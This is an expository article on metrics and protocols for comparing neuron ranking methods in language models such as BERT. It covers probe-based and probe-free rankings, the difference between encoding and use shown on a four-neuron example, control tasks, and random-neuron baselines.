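# Metrics and protocols for comparing neuron ranking methods

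## What a neuron ranking is and how one is made

A neuron ranking orders the units of a neural network by how strongly each is related to some property of the input, such as the tense of a verb or the language of a text. Interpretability researchers use rankings to find out whether a few units hold the information about a property or many units share it. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) also name steering a model's output and reducing its number of parameters as practical uses. Different methods often produce different rankings, and there is no known correct ranking to compare them with, so researchers need a separate metric to judge them.

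### Neurons, attributes and probes

A language model turns each word of a text into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the old one and from the lists of the surrounding words. The numbers in these new lists are called activations. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has twelve layers that each compute 768 numbers per word, so each word has 9,216 activations.

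In most work on rankings, a neuron is one position in such a list, for example number 412 at layer 7, and its value changes from word to word. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, use the word this way even when the number is the output of a whole layer with many internal steps. Other researchers keep the word for the units inside a layer's feed-forward block, or MLP, where the network expands the list (to 3,072 numbers in BERT) and applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, explain that this separate treatment gives a single unit a special standing that a coordinate of the layer's output lacks. They still choose the wider meaning, because earlier work found that single output coordinates in BERT also carry meaningful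 signal. The ranking methods work for both kinds of neuron because they need only one number per unit per word.

Neurons have recently become more popular again as a unit of analysis. For years, most researchers preferred features learned by a second network because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap found that an MLP neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The dispute is not over. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per word fragment to keep their predictions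 nearly unchanged. However the dispute is settled, anyone who works with neurons has to pick the right ones.

Researchers rank neurons for a property called the attribute, whose possible values are called labels. The English word "has" has three attributes, which are person (third), number (singular) and tense (present). Each attribute gets its own ranking. Linguists or automatic taggers assign the labels by annotating texts. A word's label depends on the sentence it appears in, so "make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make".

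A probe is a separate classifier that predicts a label, such as a word's tense, from a model's activations. The model stays fixed while the probe trains. If a simple probe predicts tense well on words outside its training data, the activations must contain information about tense.

A ranking of $d$ neurons is a permutation $\Pi$ of the numbers 1 to $d$, and its top-$k$ set is the first $k$ entries, $\Pi_1,\dots,\Pi_k$. Even short top-$k$ sets can be informative. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) plotted English verbs using two of the 768 neurons in a multilingual BERT, and the past and present forms fell largely into separate clouds. Across the 36 languages they studied, 35 neurons on average were enough to capture a reasonable amount of the information about an attribute.

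### Ranking by the weights of a linear probe

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, introduced the method that later papers call LINEAR. It starts with a logistic regression, a probe that gives every neuron one weight per label. For each label $z$ the probe multiplies the activations $h$ by the weights $\theta_z$, adds up the products and converts the sums into probabilities $P_\theta(z \mid h)$. Training minimises

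$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{w}\log P_\theta(z_w \mid h_w) + \lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

where $w$ runs over the training words. The score of neuron $i$ for label $z$ is then the absolute weight $|\theta_{z,i}|$.

The two penalty terms affect the ranking. The L1 penalty, $\lambda_1$ times the sum of the absolute weights, pushes most weights to exactly zero and leaves a few specialised neurons. The L2 penalty, $\lambda_2$ times the sum of the squared weights, keeps weights small but rarely zero. When two neurons carry nearly the same signal, L1 tends to keep one and discard the other, while L2 divides the weight between them. Dalvi and colleagues combine both penalties, which is known as the elastic net. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) treats L1 alone, L2 alone and the combination as three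 separate methods.

When there are many labels, a ranking method must also merge the per-label scores into one order. Dalvi and colleagues add neurons in rounds. In each round they take, for every label, the neurons that make up a certain share of that label's total weight, and they raise the share slowly from round to round. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this gives every label an equal number of places in the ranking, even if ten neurons matter for one label and only two for another. They instead sort neurons by mean absolute weight, $\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z}|\theta_{z,i}|$, where $Z$ is the set of labels, and report better results.

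A large weight is an imperfect sign of importance. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspect that weight-based rankings are sensitive to correlations between neurons, to their variance and to the penalties. For example, doubling a neuron's activations would increase its variance, and an unpenalised probe would then need only half the weight to make the same predictions. The neuron would drop in the ranking even though it carried the same information.

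### Greedy selection with a Gaussian classifier

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues select neurons by how well a probe performs with them. They look for the set $C$ of at most $k$ neurons that maximises the log-probability of the correct labels on held-out words, $\sum_w \log p(z_w \mid h_{w,C})$, where $h_{w,C}$ contains the activations of the neurons in $C$ for word $w$. They approximate this set with a greedy search that starts with the best single neuron and repeatedly adds the neuron that most increases the log-probability.

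Done naively, the search is very expensive. The first choice among 768 neurons takes 768 probes and the second takes 767 more, so a top-50 set costs roughly 38,000 trained probes for a single attribute. The GAUSSIAN method gets around this with a probe that needs training only once. It models the activations of all words with label $z$ as a multivariate normal distribution with mean $\mu_z$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_z$, and classifies by Bayes' rule:

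$$p(z \mid h_C) = \frac{p(z)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\,\mu_{z,C},\,\Sigma_{z,C})}{\sum_{z'}p(z')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C;\,\mu_{z',C},\,\Sigma_{z',C})}.$$

The probe for any subset $C$ uses the matching entries of $\mu_z$ and the matching rows and columns of $\Sigma_z$. It needs no retraining, because any subset of jointly normal variables is itself jointly normal.

The drawback is that this method assumes neuron values are normally distributed. If an informative neuron's values follow another distribution, the classifier models them badly, adding the neuron improves the score little, and the search may skip it. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) avoids the retraining in another way, by using a probe with one set of parameters that works for any combination of neurons.

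### Differences of means and overlap with labels

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a third method, PROBELESS, which trains nothing. For each label $z$ it averages the activations of all words with that label into a mean vector $q(z)$. The score of neuron $i$ is the sum of the absolute differences over all pairs of labels:

$$r_i = \sum_{z,z'\in Z}\lvert q_i(z)-q_i(z')\rvert.$$

Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 on past-tense verbs and 0.2 on present-tense verbs. Its PROBELESS score is the absolute difference, 0.7, and it ranks above any neuron whose averages are closer together. The score does not depend on how much the activations vary around their averages. Doubling a neuron's activations doubles its PROBELESS score but lowers its weight in an unpenalised linear probe. Fan and colleagues use a variant that compares the words of one concept with all other words and drops the absolute value, so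 a neuron that activates less on the concept's words than on other words ranks near the bottom.

Their comparison also includes a method that Mu and Andreas devised in 2020 to generate explanations of neurons. It sets a threshold $\delta$ at a high percentile of activations and calls a neuron active on word $w$ when its value $h_{w,i}$ exceeds $\delta$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the words on which the neuron is active and the words that have the label:

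$$R_i = \frac{\lvert\{w: h_{w,i}>\delta\}\cap\{w: z_w=z\}\rvert}{\lvert\{w: h_{w,i}>\delta\}\cup\{w: z_w=z\}\rvert}.$$

For example, suppose a neuron is active on 100 words, 80 of them in the past tense, in a text with 400 past-tense words. The intersection is 80 and the union is 420, so the score is 80/420, or about 0.19. Four-fifths of the words the neuron is active on are in the past tense, but its score is low because it is inactive on 320 of the 400 past-tense words.

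PROBELESS and IoU rate each neuron by itself, while the two probe-based methods rate it together with the others. This difference alone can produce different rankings from the same data. If two neurons are near copies and both follow tense closely, PROBELESS ranks them next to each other at the top. The greedy Gaussian search selects one, after which the other adds almost no information about tense.

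### Why nobody can look up the best ranking

We can't settle such disagreements by finding the best ranking and measuring how far each method falls short of it, because there are too many candidates to search. There are 768! possible orders of 768 neurons, a number with 1,885 digits. Looking only for the best set of a fixed size helps when the sets are very small, since there are 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples, but there are around $10^{79}$ sets of 50.

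An efficient shortcut is also unlikely. Antverg and Belinkov cite a 2007 result by Binshtok and colleagues that finding an optimal subset is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of neurons. A perfect ranking may not even exist. For every $k$, its top $k$ neurons would have to be the best set of that size, but the best pair may not include the best single neuron, because two neurons that are weak alone can complement each other.

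Even a completed search would find only the best set for one scoring rule. A different probe, or scoring by accuracy instead of log-probability, could favour other neurons. According to Fan and colleagues, human annotation does not solve the problem either, because one neuron can take part in several concepts and different sets of neurons can learn the same concept.

Researchers can compare a ranking with orders that ought to be worse. A random ranking shows how well $k$ neurons chosen at random would do. A reversed ranking has a top-$k$ set made up of the neurons the method rated lowest. If a method works at all, its ranking should beat the random one, and the random one should beat the reversed one. This is a weak test, and several methods can pass it while disagreeing about which neurons matter most.

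### Scoring a ranking with the probe that made it

Early studies tested their rankings on the probe that had produced them. Dalvi and colleagues kept the top or bottom neurons, set all other activations to zero and measured the probe's accuracy without retraining it. They also retrained the probe on the selected neurons. Durrani and colleagues ran the same kind of test with the top, random and bottom 20% of BERT's neurons. For part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), accuracy was 90.16%, 28.45% and 16.86% respectively. On a harder task about the syntactic role of words, the accuracies were closer together, at 75.13%, 71.11% and 59.13%, which Durrani and colleagues attributed to information spread redundantly across the network.

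The part-of-speech figures support the ranking less strongly than they seem to, because much of the gap between top and bottom neurons follows from the set-up. A linear probe's output depends on a sum of weights times activations. If the activations are of similar size, keeping the neurons with the largest weights preserves the largest terms of that sum, while keeping those with the smallest weights removes most of it. Durrani and colleagues measured the gap on fresh test data, but they had chosen the penalties $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ partly to widen it.

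Antverg and Belinkov found two faults in judging a ranking by its own probe. One is that the score mixes the quality of the probe with the quality of the ranking. A good probe can reach high accuracy with badly chosen neurons, and a mediocre probe can outperform a better one if its neurons are well chosen. They therefore paired each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe, and in some cases one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking.

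The other fault would remain even with a perfect probe. Probe accuracy shows that the neurons encode the attribute, meaning that a classifier can predict it from their activations, but the model may not use that information when it produces its own output. Antverg and Belinkov therefore also changed the top neurons and observed the model's word predictions. PROBELESS did better than the other two rankings in most of these tests, although it had usually done worse in the probing tests.

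## Encoding and use on a four-neuron example

Encoding and use have exact definitions, and reading the results of an intervention takes a third notion, specificity.

### Three definitions

Encoding, as before, means that a probe can predict the attribute from the neurons' activations. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, ties this test to the mutual information between the attribute $Z$ and the activations $h$:

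$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h).$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. A probe's expected loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct label) is at least $H(Z\mid h)$. An expected loss below $H(Z)$ therefore proves that the neurons carry information about the attribute, but a higher loss doesn't rule this out, because a better probe may exist.

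An activation can contain information about a quantity without helping any probe predict it. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) give the example of a normally distributed quantity $M$ with mean 0 and an activation equal to $M^2$. The activation determines the size of $M$ but not its sign, so no readout predicts $M$ with a smaller squared error than a constant guess of 0. Su and Zhang therefore distinguish encoding from decodability. Research on neuron rankings measures encoding with probes, so "encoding" in that research means decodability, and the result can depend on the type of probe.

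The model uses a set of neurons for an attribute if changing their activations changes the model's own output with respect to that attribute. Antverg and Belinkov alter a word's activations from $h$ to $h'$ and compare $g(h)$ with $g(h')$, where $g$ is all the later layers. If the two outputs differ, the later layers use something in the altered neurons, though not necessarily the attribute. Harding's stricter criterion requires the intervention to reduce the information about the attribute, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and make the model worse at its task.

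The "otherwise unchanged" condition is hard to meet. In Harding's example, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and should prefer "waves" to "wave". Its activations may encode both the number of each noun and the grammatical structure of the sentence. An intervention aimed at number could also damage the structure, and damage to either could produce the wrong verb form.

Specificity is the degree to which an intervention changes the attribute and nothing else. A tense intervention that turns "makes" into "made" is specific, while one that turns it into "prepared" has changed the verb as well. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure the same idea inside the activations. They train separate probes for attributes that the intervention should leave alone and compute

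$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\hat{P}, P),$$

where $P$ and $\hat{P}$ are such a probe's label probabilities before and after the intervention, $\delta$ is the total variation distance between them, and $m$ is the largest distance possible. If the probability of "plural" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the distance is 0.3, $m$ is 0.9 and $s$ is about 0.67. Canby and colleagues also score completeness, which is how fully the intervention changed its target. Every method they tested on BERT gave up some of one for the other. They call $s$ selectivity, but other probing research uses that word for a property of probes, so "specificity" is the safer name.

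### Where the distinction comes from

Two papers from 2020 made the difference between what a model encodes and what it uses a central issue in probing. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for the same model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

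Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but it was again about the same whether or not tense could help. In a synthetic task, they inserted a letter at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance even though the letter was irrelevant to the task.

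In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's activations and measuring how well the model still predicted words. Their removal method trains a linear classifier for the property, deletes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. Removing fine-grained part of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%. Removing the beginnings of phrases barely changed it, from 94.00% to 94.21%, even though a probe could identify them with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for guessing the most common label.

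Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no significant correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage done by removing it. Six is a small sample, and the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence than the lack of correlation. But that result shows only that the last step of word prediction does not need the information. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have processed it.

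The paper also introduced two controls. One removes an equal number of random directions, which for part of speech lowered accuracy to 56.47%. The other restores the removed labels and retrains the final layer, to check that the missing property accounts for the loss. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties, and for two of them random removal did more harm than targeted removal. With a more precise method, removing fine-grained part of speech left accuracy at 65.39%, while an equally large random removal left it at 93.85%. BERT therefore does use part of speech to predict words, but much of the original drop came from the imprecision of the earlier method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test on phrase boundaries.

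Activations can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at certain image positions flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count easily, but replacing activations had no effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a similar finding from neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise it.

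### Four neurons

These studies concern whole layers or positions in the input, whereas a ranking has to sort individual neurons. The network below is a constructed illustration, small enough to calculate everything by hand. The attribute $z$ is the tense of a verb, +1 for past and −1 for present, with equal chance. The layer has four neurons:

- **A** equals $z$, but all its outgoing weights are zero, so nothing later in the network reads it.
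- **B** equals $z$ on 90% of inputs and has the wrong sign on the other 10%.
- **C** is an exact copy of B, including the errors.
- **D** is always 1.

The model outputs "walked" if B + C is positive, "walks" if it is negative, and either word with equal probability if it is 0. If D is 0, the output is a string of punctuation instead of a word. With all four neurons intact, the model gets the tense right on 90% of inputs.

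Neurons like A have appeared in earlier constructed examples. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a network with three hidden neurons, one of which copies the input but has an outgoing weight of zero. They call such a neuron causally disconnected. Su and Zhang use the same construction to prove that decodability does not imply use. Their representation has two independent coordinates. A readout recovers the first exactly, but the model's output depends only on the second.

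### Scores computed from the activations

A probe using only A predicts $z$ with 100% accuracy, and a probe using only B or only C reaches 90%. D never varies, so a probe using only D is at chance, 50%. The mutual information with $z$ is 1 bit for A, 0.53 bits each for B and C, and 0 bits for D.

The same problem occurs with larger sets. B and C together still give 90%, because a copy adds no information. A and D together give 100%, although neither influences the choice between "walked" and "walks". Top-$k$ probe accuracy therefore rates A and D above B and C, the pair that determines the choice.

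PROBELESS compares each neuron's average activations on past-tense and present-tense inputs. A averages 1 on past-tense inputs and −1 on present-tense inputs, a difference of 2. B averages $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$ on past-tense inputs and −0.8 on present-tense inputs, a difference of 1.6. C's difference is also 1.6, and D's is 0. The ranking is A first, then B and C tied, then D.

Halving A, so that it takes the values 0.5 and −0.5, reduces its mean difference to 1 and moves it to third place behind B and C. A probe on A still reaches 100%, because A's sign is as informative as before, and the model's output stays the same because the model doesn't use A. PROBELESS now ranks the two used neurons first, but only because of A's scale. Dividing each difference by the neuron's standard deviation would return A to first place, with $1/0.5 = 2$ against $1.6/1 = 1.6$.

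With A at its original scale, both probe-based methods also choose it. Take a linear probe with one weight per neuron, and let $p$ be the probability it gives to the wrong label. Let $s$ be 1 when B has the right sign and −1 when it has the wrong one. If A and B both have positive weights, the training loss is at its minimum when

$$\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2\theta_A = \mathbb{E}[p], \qquad \lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2\theta_B = \mathbb{E}[p\,s],$$

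where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The average on the right is smaller because $s$ is negative on a tenth of inputs, so $\theta_B$ is smaller than $\theta_A$. With the L1 penalty alone, B and C get no weight at all. LINEAR therefore ranks A first, provided the penalties leave any weight in the probe.

GAUSSIAN needs a little noise in each neuron, since a normal distribution cannot have zero variance. Its greedy search then selects A first, because A alone brings the log-probability of the correct labels close to its maximum of 0. The two methods therefore both rank A as the most important neuron, although the model does not use it. This shows that rankings can agree closely and still all be wrong about which neurons the model uses.

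### Scores computed from the output

Setting A to zero changes no output. Setting only B or only C to zero changes none either, because the remaining neuron has the same sign as B + C. Setting both B and C to zero makes their sum 0 on every input, so the output depends on the coin flip and accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. A test that zeroes one neuron at a time would therefore rank B and C equal to A.

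Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so taking one away changes nothing, and testing one rock at a time finds no cause. Testing sets of neurons solves the problem, although a real layer has too many sets to try them all. B and C are an extreme case. Redundancy is common in real networks, but Mueller notes that the effects of redundant components usually add together, so removing one still has a measurable effect. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where simultaneous causes hid each other completely.

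The result also depends on the type of change. Reversing the sign of B alone makes the sum 0, which reveals the role of B that zeroing had hidden. Reversing the signs of both B and C swaps "walked" and "walks" on every input and always leaves a form of the same verb, so this intervention is fully specific to tense.

Setting D to zero ruins every output, so ranking by error rate alone would put D first. None of those errors is a change of tense, which we can detect by checking whether the output is still a form of "walk". D also has an effect only when it is forced to a value it never takes. Its value is always 1, so replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing. Makelov and colleagues call this kind of component dormant.

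Amnesic probing on the whole layer would remove every linear trace of $z$, including the signal in A, B and C, and the model would perform at chance. This would correctly show that the model uses tense, but it would not reveal that A plays no part in it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version of this pattern in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Instead of neurons, they ranked features that a second network had learned from the activations. One ranking ordered the features by their alignment with a probe for true and false statements, and the other by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 sets shared 12 features, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and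 removing random ones flipped 1%. Every answer remained a valid "True" or "False", which rules out the kind of damage that zeroing D causes. The probe-only features resemble neuron A, although flipping 6% of answers rather than 1% suggests that they have some effect on the model's output.

The table gives each score, including IoU, for the four neurons. For IoU, a neuron counts as active when its value is above 0. With this threshold, B is active on half of the inputs, and 45% of all inputs are past tense and activate B, so its score is $0.45/0.55$, or 0.82.

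| Score | A | B | C | D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe on the neuron alone | 100% | 90% | 90% | 50% | A |
| Mean difference | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | A |
| Mean difference after halving A | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | B and C |
| IoU with the past tense | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.5 | A |
| Outputs changed by zeroing the neuron alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | D |
| Outputs switched to the other tense by zeroing the neuron and its best partner | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | B and C |

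## Accuracy of a new probe trained on the top neurons

According to Fan and colleagues, the most common way to evaluate a neuron ranking is to train a new probe on its top neurons and measure how well the probe predicts the attribute. This top-$k$ probe accuracy measures encoding and works for any ranking. However, it also depends on the type of probe, on $k$ and on how well an arbitrary set of neurons would have done.

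### How to compute the score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Rank the neurons for the attribute, using the training data.
2. For each word, keep the activations of the first $k$ neurons and discard the rest.
3. Train a new probe to predict the label from these $k$ numbers.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on words outside the training data.
5. Repeat with larger values of $k$ and plot accuracy against $k$.

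If $S$ is the top-$k$ set, $f_S$ the probe trained on it and $T$ the set of test words, the score is

$$\mathrm{acc}(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{w\in T}\mathbf{1}\left[f_S(h_{w,S}) = z_w\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

Training a new probe for each set of neurons fits the weights to that set. The old probe's weights were fitted to all 768 neurons together, so they may work poorly with only the top ten.

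Each ranking produces one curve, and a higher curve means a better ranking, but the curves of two rankings can cross. A ranking that starts with two excellent neurons and continues with poor ones may score higher than another at $k=2$ but lower at $k=100$, so a comparison at a single $k$ can mislead.

A curve of accuracy against the number of neurons $k$ can also reveal a bad probe. Adding neurons to a set never removes information, so $I(Z;h_S) \le I(Z;h_{S'})$ whenever $S'$ contains $S$. An ideal classifier would therefore do at least as well with more neurons. If the measured accuracy clearly falls as $k$ grows, the probe is at fault.

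### Pairing every ranking with two probes

Antverg and Belinkov designed an experiment to separate the quality of a ranking from the quality of the probe. They compared seven rankings, which were those from LINEAR, GAUSSIAN and PROBELESS, the reverse of each, and a random order. They trained both a linear and a Gaussian probe on the top $k$ neurons of each ranking, for $k$ up to 150. Every ranking was therefore evaluated with at least one probe that had not been used to produce it.

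They ran this on multilingual BERT with nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers (2, 7 and 12). Not every language has every attribute, so there were 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer in total. They trained and tested each probe only on words that have the relevant attribute, so the data for a tense probe excluded words without a tense.

In almost half of the combinations, as one would hope, all three methods' rankings beat the random order and the random order beat all three reversed rankings, whichever probe was used for evaluation.

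The remaining combinations followed two other patterns. In the pattern Antverg and Belinkov label G>L, the Gaussian probe was so accurate that, beyond a certain $k$, it did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with LINEAR's own ranking. In the L>G pattern, the Gaussian probe's accuracy was mediocre, began to fall early as neurons were added, and sometimes dropped below that of always guessing the most common label. The linear probe then did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe did with GAUSSIAN's own ranking.

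These two patterns undermine the older practice of testing each ranking only with its own probe. In an L>G case, a researcher who compared LINEAR with GAUSSIAN this way would conclude that LINEAR's ranking was better, even if they had accidentally reversed it. Accuracy falls as neurons are added, and the Gaussian probe must be the cause, because adding neurons cannot remove information. According to Antverg and Belinkov, the probe fails when few or none of the neurons that are informative about an attribute have normally distributed activations.

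They also grouped the curves with a clustering algorithm, and the three groups matched the three patterns. They had set the number of groups to three, so the clustering does not prove that exactly three patterns exist. A second multilingual model, XLM-R, gave very similar results, with most combinations showing the same pattern in both models.

Comparisons that keep the probe fixed are more reliable. Across the 156 combinations, each probe did significantly better with a method's ranking than with a random one, and significantly better with a random ranking than with a reversed one. Top-$k$ accuracy can therefore distinguish a sensible ranking from a bad one when the same probe is used for both. With the ranking fixed, the Gaussian probe significantly outperformed the linear one on six of the seven rankings at 10 neurons and on five at both 50 and 150, so the choice of probe also affects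 accuracy.

### Why the better ranking depends on $k$

With few neurons, the linear probe did better with GAUSSIAN's ranking than with LINEAR's, even though LINEAR's ranking comes from a linear probe's weights. This difference was statistically significant at 10 neurons. At 150 neurons, LINEAR's ranking was significantly better.

GAUSSIAN has the early advantage because its greedy search selects a small set of neurons by how well that set performs. LINEAR takes its ranking from a probe trained on all 768 neurons, so a large weight means that a neuron helps when combined with the other 767. Suppose that five neurons carry nearly identical copies of the strongest signal. An L2 penalty divides the weight among them, so a weaker neuron with a distinct signal can rank above all five. This lowers the accuracy of a probe trained on only the first few neurons, though it doesn't affect the full probe.

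Antverg and Belinkov give two reasons why GAUSSIAN's advantage disappears as more neurons are selected. First, its greedy search tests all 768 single neurons but only 767 of the 294,528 possible pairs, and the share it tests keeps shrinking as the set grows. Second, it assumes that activations are normally distributed, so it can miss informative neurons. They conclude that GAUSSIAN is good at finding a few specific neurons but misses many others, while LINEAR is steadier across set sizes. PROBELESS usually gave lower accuracy than both.

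### Control tasks and memorization

A probe can also score well by memorizing words. If "the" is always a determiner in the training data, a probe that recognizes "the" from its activations can label it correctly without any general information about parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorizing.

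A control task gives each word type (distinct word in the vocabulary) a random label, which the word keeps in every sentence of the training and test data. For part-of-speech tagging, "walked" might be labeled a determiner and "the" a plural noun. Hewitt and Liang draw the labels with about the same frequencies as the real ones, so that guessing is equally hard in both tasks. Because the labels follow no linguistic rule, a probe has to learn each word's label separately, and it can only guess the label of a word that is missing from the training data.

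Control-task selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}.$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the control labels with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control labels, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one can memorize labels for nearly the whole vocabulary. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular method for limiting probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

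When Antverg and Belinkov applied control tasks to their two probes, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian one with every ranking, once $k$ was large enough. They conclude that the Gaussian probe tends to memorize. This is plausible because the Gaussian probe fits many more values. For each label, it estimates $k$ means and $k(k+1)/2$ variances and covariances from $k$ neurons. With 50 neurons that is 1,325 values, whereas a linear probe has 50 weights and a constant.

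Memorization also helps to explain the G>L pattern, which includes most of the part-of-speech combinations. Many parts of speech, such as pronouns and determiners, consist of a short list of words, which a probe can memorize. Antverg and Belinkov removed labels with fewer than 100 word types to make this harder, but it evidently remained possible. Some of the Gaussian probe's high accuracy is therefore due to memorization rather than the quality of the neurons it was given.

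Control tasks are meant to measure a probe's ability to memorize, but success on random labels also depends on the activations, because a probe can only memorize words whose activations it can tell apart. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two ELMo layers, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), which implies control accuracies of 71.2% and 65.2%. The type of probe was the same, so most of the difference in control accuracy presumably comes from the activations. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

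The same can happen with two top-$k$ sets. One set may be less selective because its neurons identify words more clearly, even if both sets encode the attribute equally well. Selectivity is therefore easiest to interpret when two probes use the same neurons. When the same type of probe is trained on two different sets, researchers should report both accuracies, not only their difference.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity and a separate test led to opposite conclusions about a method that has a language model produce the label in response to a prompt. On a control version of part-of-speech tagging, the method reached 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This small gap made it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. Activations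 do contain such information, because each control label depends only on which word it belongs to, and activations contain information about the word.

Control tasks remain in use on newer models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy. A control task is useful only if its random labels follow the shortcut that a probe might take. For grammatical attributes that shortcut is usually the identity of the word, but other kinds of data need other random labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B produce while reasoning step by step, to predict whether transplanting an activation will lead to a correct direct answer. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well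 just by detecting the position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat the shuffled version.

### Random neurons as a baseline

Fan and colleagues measured how accurate a probe is when trained on random neurons. They ranked BERT's neurons for each part of speech and trained a linear probe without penalties on the top 30, 50, 70 and 100. The table shows the accuracies, averaged over all parts of speech and all layers. Lasso and Ridge are their names for ranking neurons by the weights of a linear probe with an L1 and an L2 penalty, respectively.

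| Neurons in the set | Ridge | Lasso | PROBELESS | IoU | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 70 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

A probe trained on 30 random neurons reaches an accuracy of 0.81, and one trained on 100 reaches 0.92. Between these two sizes, Ridge's lead over random selection shrinks from 14 points to 6, and PROBELESS's lead shrinks from 11 to 4. At 100 neurons, the four ranking methods are within 3 points of each other. An accuracy of 0.95 with 100 neurons is therefore only 3 points better than choosing the neurons at random.

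This is partly because a larger random set is more likely to contain good neurons by chance. If 20 of a layer's 768 neurons are highly informative, a random set of 30 misses all 20 about 45% of the time, but a random set of 100 does so only about 6% of the time.

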